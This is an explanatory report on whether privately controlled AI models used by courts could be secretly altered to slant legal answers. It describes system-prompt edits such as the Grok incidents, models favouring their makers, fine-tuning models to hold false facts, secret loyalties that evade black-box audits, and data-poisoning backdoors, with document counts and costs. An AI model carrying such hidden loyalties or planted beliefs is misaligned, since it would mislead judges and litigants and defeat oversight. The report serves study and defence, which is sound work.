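# Tampering risk in privately owned AI models used by courts: who can alter a model's answers and whether it would be noticed

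## How do courts use AI models, and who runs them?

Judges and court staff use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to research law, summarise filings and draft text. A few have also asked a model what a word in a contract commonly means. Private companies train and run most of these models and can change them at any time, so courts that use them depend on people outside the court not to tamper with them. Tampering means an undisclosed, deliberate change meant to shift a model's answers on legal questions in someone's favour. Ordinary errors, such as invented case citations, are not meant to favour anyone. Anyone with a legal database can check a citation, but a slanted account of what a word means is harder to catch because it can be fluent and plausible, and no single record would expose it.

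### What judges use the models for

The best figures for American federal courts come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), forthcoming in the Sedona Conference Journal. They drew a random sample of 502 from a population of 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied in December 2025. Of the respondents, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of the tools listed. Specialist legal products were the most widely used. The AI research features of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, had been used by 38.4%, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT.

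Legal research was the most common use of AI, with 30.0% of judges reporting it for themselves and 39.8% for the clerks and others in their chambers. Document review was second, at 15.5% of judges. Few judges reported using AI for work closer to the ruling. Of the 110 who answered the question about their own use, two used it to draft documents filed in cases, five to inform decisions and two to make them.

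Fewer than a quarter of the sampled judges replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Even if the respondents were typical, the headline figure has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points at this sample size. Only six appeals judges answered, though appeals courts' readings of a statute bind other courts. Several judges wrote that they were unsure whether their staff used AI, and Jaitley and colleagues think under-reporting of staff use is more likely than over-reporting. One respondent used no AI tools but received research findings from a spouse who did. The figures are now a year old, and the main legal products have changed since.

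Reports from individual courtrooms suggest a wider range of uses than the survey's averages. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes federal judges trying the tools on jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, had used one during a hearing to research a point that had just come up. Two federal judges acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors, according to PYMNTS, a business news outlet. The chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee had already written letters about made-up citations in two judges' orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*. Those citations reached issued orders even though false citations are among the easiest errors to check.

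State courts differ in which AI systems they use. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* reports that New Jersey's court administration built its own system for judges. New York's courts approved the free version of ChatGPT and barred paid subscriptions, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*. The American Arbitration Association's *Can Judges Use AI?* mentions a Michigan Supreme Court pilot with a company called Learned Hand.

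Some courts abroad give AI models more of the work. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese court whose judges use language models to generate full opinions in civil and commercial cases. Brazil's justice system has deployed AI tools to reduce its backlog, and one Brazilian decision drafted with ChatGPT cited precedent that did not exist. A slanted model could influence a ruling more in a court where it writes the whole opinion than in one where a clerk uses it to find cases.

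### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce differently worded answers. The model computes the probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training.

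Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, many of them from the internet. This gives it a broad command of language but does not train it to answer questions. Curl and colleagues give the example of asking "What is landscaping?" of a model that has only been pretrained. It might continue with "What is hiking? What is baseball?" because lists of questions are common in its training text.

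Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant with chosen habits and values. Developers train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, or against written principles. This can take far less data than the earlier training, and a few dozen examples can be enough to teach a model to follow instructions and be polite. The data also comes from a narrow group of researchers and hired workers, and increasingly from other models. Curl and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve" to Nigerian and Kenyan workers who produced much of its post-training data, since the word is more common in formal English in those countries. Without anyone intending it, a small group's usage affected the output of a model trained on a large part of the internet.

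After training, the weights don't change until the company retrains or replaces the model, but several other things affect what the user reads. The operator usually begins every conversation with a system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that the user normally doesn't see and the operator can rewrite without changing the weights. Many products also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database for relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, so the answer draws on both the documents and the model's training. An output filter may then block or replace the answer. A well-known example is the Chinese model DeepSeek's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square.

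### From the judge's screen to the laboratory

Suppose a law clerk in a federal court opens CoCounsel, the AI assistant that Thomson Reuters sells to lawyers and courts, and asks whether a claim was filed too late. The answer depends on the court, the vendor, the laboratory that trained the model, and usually a cloud company.

A court chooses the product and words the question, but controls little else. According to Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel, Practical Law, and CoCounsel to be provided* (2025), the central administrative office of the federal courts signed a multi-year contract with options for more than 25,000 people across the judiciary to use CoCounsel. The company did not disclose the terms. Individual courts vet AI products unevenly. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, said in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI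 Adoption* that the 94 federal districts have in effect 94 independent IT departments and no common standards. He told Law360 that courts had been "woefully deficient" in vetting AI platforms.

The vendor controls the software around the model. In *CoCounsel Legal, Reimagined. Fewer Steps. Bigger Outcomes*, Ashraf and Colbert (2026), two heads of product at Thomson Reuters, write that the company designs the workflows, directs their execution and supplies documents from Westlaw and from Practical Law, its library of legal guidance. They place the Claude Agent SDK at what they call the model layer. This is a toolkit from the AI company Anthropic for building software that uses its model, Claude, to plan and carry out tasks. They also call the architecture "model-agnostic", which implies that the vendor could replace Claude with another company's model. Thomson Reuters (2026) put the rebuilt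 CoCounsel Legal on general sale in the United States in August. The court contract's terms are not public, so it is unclear how many federal chambers already have this version.

A judge who turns on CoCounsel's judicial setting gets what Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal* (2026) calls a "neutral-stance default", plus ready-made workflows for tasks such as checking limitation periods and comparing issues across briefs. Thomson Reuters decides what counts as neutral, presumably through standing instructions that the judge does not read. A single edit to the setting would affect every court that uses it.

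Vendors often use a laboratory's model through a cloud host. LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters' main rival, is the more explicit of the two about its hosts. *Lexis+ AI Legal Research Platform & AI Assistant* lists Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services Bedrock as its infrastructure. The host controls the machines and the software that carries questions to the model and returns its answers.

The laboratory controls the weights. It chooses the training data, does the post-training and decides when a new version replaces an old one. Vendors normally reach its model through an API, which lets outside software send questions to a hosted model and receive answers, so they can observe the model's behavior but cannot inspect its weights. The user may not know which laboratory is involved. LexisNexis' *General AI in Lexis+® with Protégé* lists models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to the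 company's launch announcement, a default setting called Best Fit can choose among them automatically.

Sometimes the company that trains the model also supplies the tool. Thomson Reuters has trained its own model, Thomson, which by default runs the bulk document review tool in its CoCounsel product. When a New York judge uses the free version of ChatGPT, no legal vendor is involved, and OpenAI sets the system prompt, any filters and the weights.

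### What judges have written about the risk

The judicial debate starts from a concurring opinion that Judge Kevin Newsom wrote in May 2024 in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the south-eastern United States, had to decide whether an insurer owed a legal defence to James Snell, who had installed an in-ground trampoline and was sued over a child's injury. The parties disagreed about whether the work was "landscaping", a word the policy did not define. Newsom gives great weight to ordinary meaning, the sense an ordinary reader would give a legal text, which many judges treat as the starting point of interpretation. Dictionaries did not settle the question for him, so he had a clerk ask ChatGPT.

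ChatGPT's definition of landscaping included paths and fences as well as plants. When asked directly, it said that installing an in-ground trampoline could count as landscaping, while Google's Bard gave a less definite answer. The court instead based its decision on Snell's insurance application, which is part of the policy under Alabama law. In it, Snell had stated that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. Newsom joined that ruling and wrote separately to propose that judges consider language models as one aid among several, mainly because the models are trained on a very wide range of everyday writing and so can predict how ordinary people use words.

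Three opinions in the D.C. Court of Appeals case *Ross v. United States* (2025) discuss judges' use of AI models. The court voted two to one to reverse Niya Ross's conviction for animal cruelty, which arose from her leaving her dog in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes on a 98-degree day. The judges disagreed about whether common knowledge could fill gaps in the evidence that the dog would have suffered. Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in those conditions was harmful and got an unqualified yes. His three clerks each asked the same question and got slightly different answers, all beginning with yes. Deahl conceded that ChatGPT is not a good proxy for common knowledge.

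Judge Vijay Shanker, writing for the majority, shared that doubt and asked ChatGPT what a used Dodge Intrepid from an earlier case would have been worth. It gave a likely value of $3,000 to $5,000, although the court had held in that case that the evidence did not prove a value of even $1,000. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and the answer moved close to the court's position. Nobody had altered the model, so a change in an answer is not by itself a sign of tampering.

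In his concurrence, Judge John Howard approved of both colleagues' use of the tool because neither had delegated the decision to it. But he worried that if a judge uploads briefs before the court has announced the panel, people with access to the AI company's data could learn which judges are on it. An insider could also use the same access to identify which case a question belonged to, which would make it easier to alter answers in that case only, though Howard did not raise this risk.

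None of the *Ross* opinions considers deliberate alteration of the model. Newsom had done so, briefly. He asked whether prospective litigants might corrupt the data on which models train, and he noted that the AI companies might be litigants themselves. He called this a real concern but hardly an insurmountable one, and gave three main replies:

- The volume of text is too great. It seemed to him "almost inconceivable" that anyone could secretly add enough material to matter, when GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, had trained on more than 400 billion words.
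- Corruption would be bad business. He doubted that an AI company would see a long-term interest in corrupting its own product to gain an advantage in a single case.
- Judges can compare. Putting the question to several models would reduce, if not remove, whatever risk from a company was left.

He added that a litigant would find it hard to plant text after the fact, because models train on data only up to a cutoff date.

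Newsom's concurrence treats a model as a product of its training text and leaves out post-training, system prompts and retrieval. The argument from volume therefore doesn't cover a company that rewrites a system prompt, and the argument from timing doesn't cover a web page that the model reads while answering a question. The business argument is about what a company would want, but one of its employees may act differently. Comparing models helps only if they are independent of one another, which is hard to judge from the outside. CoCounsel uses Claude and Lexis offers it too, so a judge who checks one product against the other may be consulting the same model twice.

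Curl and colleagues reject Newsom's proposal outright, arguing that private control makes these models unfit to serve as a source of ordinary meaning and that subtle manipulation is much easier to introduce than to detect. Much of this disagreement is about facts that experiments can settle, so the following sections test Newsom's replies against experimental evidence, starting with what a model's owner can do.

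## How could the company that owns a model shift its legal answers?

The company that runs a model can change the text the model receives before a question, the software that screens its answers, or the model's weights. Changing the text can take minutes, while changing the weights takes more work but can produce a slant that persists when a user challenges it. Researchers have demonstrated several of these changes in experiments, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, served the public an altered chatbot three times in 2025. None of those incidents involved a court or a point of law, so the evidence on legal answers concerns what a company could do.

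### Rewriting the system prompt

If the operator adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to read insurance exclusions narrowly, the model's answers can shift in every conversation that uses that prompt. The operator can limit the instruction to one subject, one customer or one product setting, such as CoCounsel's judicial setting.

Small changes in wording may be enough to shift a model's legal answers. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) showed that very subtle changes in a judge's wording of a question can lead a chatbot to opposite readings of a legal text. The model also receives text from the company operating it, and changes to that text can presumably have the same effect.

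Planting a false fact through the prompt has a weakness, though, because the model may reveal where the fact came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, put false facts into the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the unmodified model answered as if a false fact were true, it almost always named the prompt as the source, either in the answer or in the reasoning it wrote first.

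In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 prompts for each false fact, making each prompt as convincing as they could, and gave the most effective one to Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta. The model used the false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when a second model argued against it.

Neither experiment tested an instruction about how to read a legal text. Such an instruction would probably be harder to expose by argument, because it would not have to contradict any fact. If a product hides the model's reasoning, users also can't see whether that reasoning mentions the prompt.

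### What happened with Grok

The clearest public record of altered prompts concerns Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on employees and one on a faulty update.

In February, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI reversed the change.

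On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised modification and bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, change its review process and set up a 24-hour monitoring team, according to SpaceDaily.

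The third incident came less than two months later. An update on July 7 restored old instructions that xAI had meant to retire, and it stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

All three explanations come from xAI itself. The February change comes closest to tampering, because someone made it deliberately and without disclosing it, and it protected the company's owner. But it affected answers about news, not law. Grok's answers on X are also public, so thousands of people could compare odd ones. If a company altered the prompt for court accounts only, far fewer people would see the results, and because judges' conversations are private, each would see only their own.

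xAI also changed Grok's politics on purpose. The New York Times took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11 the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. About a third had moved to the left, as FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper, so the control was imprecise. One of the instructions from that month told Grok to assume that some media information is biased, as Fortune (2025) reported.

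A single answer seems easier to control. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. These were open decisions by the owner about political questions, so they are not tampering in the sense used here. But a company that can change such an answer can probably also change the answer to a legal question, such as one about landscaping.

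### Blocking or replacing answers

An output filter can be as narrow as a list of blocked names. Filters mostly remove text, so they are poorly suited to slanting an explanation of what a word means, and a judge who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. They could still remove an unwelcome precedent or argument from a list of results, which is harder to notice than a refusal.

Curl and colleagues asked o3-mini, a model from the American company OpenAI, for existing legislation that could inspire a law narrowly aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI. The model refused to answer. When they asked about OpenAI's competitor Anthropic instead, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

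The test shows that, on one occasion, the product treated two similar requests differently when the company's name changed. Curl and colleagues describe this as filtering, but a refusal that the model learned in training would look the same from outside. They don't say how many times they repeated the test, and a model's answer to the same question can vary by chance. The result also doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI intended the difference, or whether o3-mini would have favoured OpenAI when interpreting an existing statute. To support any of those conclusions, a researcher would need to test many requests involving many companies and compare the results with those from other firms' models.

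### Do models favour the companies that made them?

Finke and Casper (2026) ran a test of that kind in *Corporate Loyalty*, using news instead of law. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 question templates, and had other models grade how favourable each response was. They registered their hypotheses and method in advance.

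The score measures how much more favourably a company's models treat bad news about that company than bad news about others, after allowing for differences between models, stories, templates and graders. A score of 1 would mean the models were entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04, all very unlikely to be due to chance. Alibaba's, Meta's and Google's models showed no such effect. The bias is too small to notice in ordinary conversation, which would make it useful to a company with a case in court.

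Other evidence is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) had models read a social media post that tagged one AI company or another, then estimate the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI, and Google's Gemini leaned against Google. Finke and Casper tested three models from each of the four companies whose models favoured their maker, and in each case the newest model was the least partial. That could be real progress, or the newer models may have been better at recognising a test.

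Finke and Casper did not establish a cause. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or trained them on text by its own employees, who tend to write favorably about it. The behavior might also have emerged even though no part of the training was meant to produce it.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) makes the innocent explanations more credible. When researchers told a model that it was another company's model, its preference between the companies reversed. Models told that they were "Kingo", a fictional model, strongly preferred Kingo's maker, which was also fictional.

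Grok 4 did something similar. When a user asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI described this as a fault and adjusted the prompt, according to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. So a model that favours its maker is not proof of tampering, and a company that did tamper could explain the bias as a fault.

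### Choosing the principles and examples for post-training

Post-training changes the weights, so its effects carry into every product that uses the model. Since late 2022 Anthropic has used Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Curl and colleagues note that Anthropic published the list for an early model and that much of it, such as discouraging torture, is uncontroversial, but they object that a private company chose it.

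The current version of Claude's principles bears more directly on courts. In a passage that Finke and Casper quote, Anthropic tells Claude to be "quite cautious" about legal, financial and reputational harms to the company that result from Claude's own actions. Elsewhere, it asks Claude to be even-handed on political and social topics. Both passages are public, so neither is tampering, but a company could write an unpublished principle in the same style about how to read liability clauses.

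A company could also slant the training examples without changing the principles. Suppose it hires lawyers to write example answers about employment contracts, mostly from firms that defend employers. The model could learn their interpretations even if nothing they wrote was false. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* gives some idea of how far this bias could spread. It describes experiments that trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The effect weakened as questions moved away from the training topics, but it still influenced the models' behaviour on a separate task.

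This makes post-training a broad tool, so the company risks detection. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, regard systematic political bias as the least worrying kind of subversion because standard evaluations find it fairly easily. Those evaluations may not catch a shift in legal answers, however, because a test for political bias would not necessarily include questions about arbitration clauses, and someone would have to think of writing them.

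### Fine-tuning a model to hold a false fact

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, can target a single claim. The best-studied version uses synthetic documents, which are invented texts, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat the claim as true. Researchers developed it for safety work, such as testing how a model behaves when it is mistaken about its situation. They say a model "believes" a claim if it consistently answers and acts as though the claim were true.

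Slocum and colleagues compared this method with prompting and direct editing on 24 false facts. Some concerned recent events, such as a golfer's decision about joining a new league. Others were plausible technical falsehoods, and a few were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts.

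They then tried to talk the models out of what they had learned:

- They told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. This only slightly reduced its adherence to the planted facts.
- They asked it to find the error in a passage that repeated the planted claim. It usually failed, except with the least plausible facts.
- They had a second model point out contradictions over four turns of debate. The fine-tuned models mostly held their position, and some cited supporting details from the invented documents.

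A further test used six facts and Qwen3-32B, a model built for step-by-step reasoning. Giving the model longer to reason had almost no effect on the planted claims. A judge who asks a fine-tuned model to double-check its answer may therefore get the same answer with a longer justification.

The absurd facts were the hardest to plant securely. A slanted answer on a disputed point of law is more like the plausible facts, since competent lawyers argue both sides and basic knowledge about the world rules out neither. This is an inference, because Slocum and colleagues did not test value judgments, which many legal questions mix with facts about usage. The published example closest to law may be in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which includes models trained on the false claim that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban they actually rejected.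 The training left traces inside the models, but finding them takes access that a court doesn't have.

The effect can also depend on specific conditions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage actions favouring one politician under a particular condition. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% of test conversations about a different politician. A company might similarly train a model to slant its answers only in disputes that name the company, though these experiments did not test that with legal questions.

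Sutradhar and Roger then combined training with prompting. They fine-tuned one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each time putting the relevant fact in a labelled part of the prompt. They wanted the model to treat whatever appeared there as its own knowledge, including facts that were not in its training. On simple questions about such new facts, the original model acted on the fact without mentioning its source 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

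The owner of a model like this could change what it treats as true by editing one line of text, and the model would be less likely to mention the line. However, the new facts used to test the method came from the same generator as the training facts, which makes the test easier. When challenged, the models also backed down more often than models trained on only one fact.

In the same experiments, training models on a single fact also made them worse at telling real things from invented ones. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a company's routine capability checks might not reveal that anything had happened.

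### Editing stored facts directly

Because a model has no table of facts that an engineer can open and correct, researchers have found ways to locate weights that matter for a particular association, such as the one between cakes and an oven temperature, and overwrite them without ordinary training. This direct editing is in principle the narrowest change to the weights.

Editing a model works badly for anything complicated. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a leading editing method, and found that it often planted one aspect of a claim without its consequences. The edited models performed poorly on related tasks and abandoned the claim when challenged. The comparison put editing at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers had to break each detailed story into single-sentence edits to suit the method. But a legal interpretation is also detailed, so an edited model might say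 that landscaping excludes trampolines and then contradict itself when a clerk asks about swings.

### People, records and money

AI companies do not publish how many employees could make such changes alone. The table gives rough estimates based on the Grok incidents and the published experiments.

| Means | Fewest people likely to be needed | Records inside the company | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
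| System prompt | One, if review is weak or avoidable | Edit history and the prompt text | Minutes to hours of staff time |
| Output filter | One or two engineers | Code changes and logs of blocked answers | Hours to days of staff time |
| Principles and post-training data | One to slip in examples, a team to redirect the whole process | Data, instructions to those who write it, training logs | Little beyond training already planned |
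| Fine-tuning on one claim | One or two, plus whoever approves the release | Documents, training logs, a new set of weights | Perhaps hundreds of dollars for a mid-sized model, plus days or weeks of staff time |
| Direct editing | One or two, plus whoever approves the release | A new set of weights and perhaps the editing code | Little computing, days of specialist time |

The fine-tuning figure is based on the experiments that included the Kansas claim, where the synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens. At that length, 40,000 documents come to 20 million tokens. Writing them once would cost about $240 at $12 per million tokens, the price Chauvin and colleagues quote for output from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and revising them would add to that. By the usual rule of thumb for computing needs, training a model with 70 billion weights on those documents and an equal amount of ordinary text would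 take one high-end AI chip about half a day. The leading commercial models may be many times larger, but the expense would still be very small for their owners.

Deploying the altered weights is harder than making them, because a company normally tests a new version before release and several people may see that it exists. They may not notice anything strange in it, though. Anthropic says on its alignment research blog that it trains Claude partly on synthetic documents that reflect its written principles, the same basic technique used in the belief experiments. At a company that trains models this way, an extra batch of documents would look routine unless somebody read it.

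An investigation might identify the person responsible from internal records. Those records are of little use to a judge, who can't see them, and an insider who controls the logs may be able to change them too.

### Would a company have a reason to do it?

Curl and colleagues argue that judges who rely on a model for ordinary meaning give its creator a "hidden channel of influence". They reason that AI companies shape what their models say and have commercial and ideological interests, and that outsiders cannot verify what values a company has built in. They conclude that a judge who defers to the model's reading of a statute hands part of the decision to a company that may have a stake in it. For example, they suggest that xAI could train Grok to read contracts and statutes in ways that favour Musk, Tesla and SpaceX, which have many legal disputes under way.

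Curl and colleagues anticipate two objections. The first is that judges already rely on clerks. But judges choose and employ their clerks, and most would object to a clerk taking instructions from OpenAI, even if the clerk had shown no bias. The second is that dictionaries have publishers too. Curl and colleagues answer that a dictionary defines a word in isolation, while a model will apply the word to the facts of the case, so a judge is likely to defer to the model more.

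The clerk comparison is the strongest part of the argument because it holds even if no company has misbehaved. The claim that a company could slant Grok's legal readings "just as easily (and undetectably)" as it censored criticism of Musk is weaker. That censorship came from one line in a prompt, and users found it. A slant trained into the model would be harder to find but also harder to produce, and no published experiment cited here has produced one on a disputed legal text.

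Judge Newsom answered that corruption would be bad business, which is a reasonable argument, at least for single cases. A company that sells its model to banks, hospitals and governments would risk losing those customers for a better chance in one lawsuit, without knowing whether the judge would use its model. If the plan required post-training, several employees might learn of it, and any of them could tell a reporter or a court.

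A company may have more reason to tamper if it wants a general advantage rather than a win in one case. AI companies have a stake in how courts read copyright law, liability rules and their own standard contracts. A slight lean in the company's favour on those subjects could help it in many cases at once, and the company wouldn't need to guess which judge would ask. The lean would also be easier to deny, since models can favour their makers without anyone planning it.

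Who makes the decision also matters, because at a company under one person's control, the long-term company interest that Newsom wrote of may be hard to separate from the owner's. Musk's other companies go to court often, and he has publicly ordered changes to Grok's answers. Waldon and colleagues note that he has also announced plans to train Grok on "all court cases" and predicted that it will give compelling legal verdicts. The usual commercial restraint could therefore be weaker at the company that makes Grok, though none of this shows that he would tamper with a legal answer.

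This restraint is even weaker for an individual employee, who does not bear the company's losses and may want a relative to win a case, hold strong political views or take a bribe. If xAI's accounts are true, employees twice made unauthorised changes to what Grok told the public, and the second time someone got around the review process. This is evidence that a model's answers can be changed without many employees knowing, at least through the prompt, where one person was apparently enough.

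*A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that AI developers restrict access to training on the assumption that anyone, including executives, might abuse it. It defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed orientation towards a particular actor's interests that someone has deliberately given to a model. The actor could be a company, an executive or a state. Limits on executives are perhaps the hardest to enforce, because the people who enforce them usually report to the executives.

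### Vendors, cloud hosts and governments

A legal vendor can shift answers through the prompt, the filters and the retrieved documents, but it usually can't change the weights. Courts and law firms are its main customers, so it would lose more than a laboratory if judges stopped trusting it. But law firms and their corporate clients have a direct interest in the answers that judges receive, and a large client might bribe one of the vendor's employees.

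A cloud host could insert text into a conversation or load different weights, and customers might have trouble telling either from maintenance. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Four of those models were on Microsoft Azure, which LexisNexis lists among its hosts, and the checks detected two likely changes there. The causes weren't determined, and nothing suggests tampering, since providers have ordinary reasons to update software and hardware. A host probably has less interest in most lawsuits than a litigant does, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google are regularly in court themselves.

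Governments can put legal or commercial pressure on a model's owner, or work through insiders. DeepSeek's models avoid criticism of President Xi Jinping and questions about the Hong Kong protests and Tiananmen Square. The pattern matches Chinese state censorship, though Curl and colleagues don't trace it to a particular order. American pressure has taken a different form. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute about military and surveillance uses of Claude, not its answers about the law. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026.

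A state acting in secret could steal an engineer's credentials or recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne name states and insiders among the main threats to the integrity of AI models. They describe a hypothetical operation in which Chinese intelligence uses stolen credentials to learn how a company filters its training data, then plants text that will pass the filters. Governments are also the most frequent litigants in many courts, and the federal government is a party to every federal criminal case. A prosecutor's office has no obvious way to alter Claude or ChatGPT, but a national government has several, and it can often forbid a company to talk about them.

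## How much text and money would it take to shift a model through its training data?

People outside an AI company can't edit its system prompts or weights, but they can publish text that the company may later collect and train on. Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change what the model does. Judge Newsom, in his Eleventh Circuit concurrence, thought it almost inconceivable that anyone could secretly add enough text to matter.

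Experiments have shown that a few hundred documents can train a model to react strangely to a rare phrase. Nobody has shown that an outsider can create a lasting bias in a commercial model's answers to an ordinary legal question. Trying might cost a few thousand dollars or tens of millions. The range is so wide mainly because researchers don't know whether the effect depends on the amount of planted text or on its share of the training data.

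### A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* reports the largest pretraining experiments on this question, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. The models ranged in size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or individual weights. Larger models were trained on more text, up to about 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training text. Each document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

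The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. In the largest model's training text, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three novels, or 0.00016% of the total. Their share of the smallest model's training text was about twenty times larger, yet the effect was similar in both models. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which Souly and colleagues suggest offsets the dilution.

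This weakens Newsom's argument from volume. The largest model was trained on about half as many words as the 400 billion he cited, and three novels' worth of planted text was enough to change its behavior.

Smaller tests also suggested that success depends on the number of planted examples. In one, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Other tests used fine-tuning, including on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model Newsom had mentioned. On a Llama model, using a hundred times as many clean examples made little difference. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom a litigant could try to recruit, but Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less.

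The main experiments stopped after pretraining, so they don't show whether the backdoor would survive the post-training that companies apply to commercial models. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. More complex behaviour might also need more planted documents.

### Why a backdoor differs from a slanted answer

The trigger phrase in these experiments appears only in the planted documents, so nothing else in the training text counteracts them. "Landscaping" appears on a great many web pages, and each use reinforces the word's ordinary meaning, which works against a planted one.

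A backdoor also does nothing until someone enters the trigger. A judge who asks about landscaping won't type a rare string by accident, and a page of gibberish would obviously be a fault. A litigant would want the answer to lean slightly and plausibly in their favor, however the judge words the question.

A trigger could also be something that appears naturally in a case, such as a company's name. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to operate a computer, after planting text in the training data that linked a trigger to a harmful command. A company name in a file location worked much better as a trigger than a rare string. The backdoor survived every later stage of training and was stronger in larger models.

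That needed far more text than Souly and colleagues had used, since the planted documents made up 0.1% of the training set. When Hu and colleagues cut the rare-string version to 2,500 documents, the model produced the command on only 1.4% of test prompts, and they ran that test once. The planted behaviour was also a fixed piece of text that the model could memorise, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that can't be memorised this way would last as well. Reading contracts in favour of a named company would be behaviour that can't be memorised this way.

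### Experiments on lasting preferences

The experiments most similar to slanting a legal answer try to change a model's preference without a trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues first did this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), using models of up to 7 billion parameters and a training set of 100 billion tokens. They replaced 0.1% of the text with simulated conversations in which an assistant always took the same side in a comparison. Half of the 100 comparisons were between products, such as two brands of printer, and half were factual.

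After post-training, the models still leaned towards the planted side, including on questions whose wording was new to them. One model's answer to a user was that Texas is smaller than California. The planted text seems to have covered all 100 comparisons, which would be about a million tokens for each.

Zhang and colleagues trained their models on only about 5% of the text in a full training run, so the result may not carry over to a finished commercial model. They tested smaller amounts of planted text only for making a model produce gibberish, where 0.001% was enough. That figure is weak evidence of how much text it would take to shift a model's preferences, for the same reason that the 250-document figure is.

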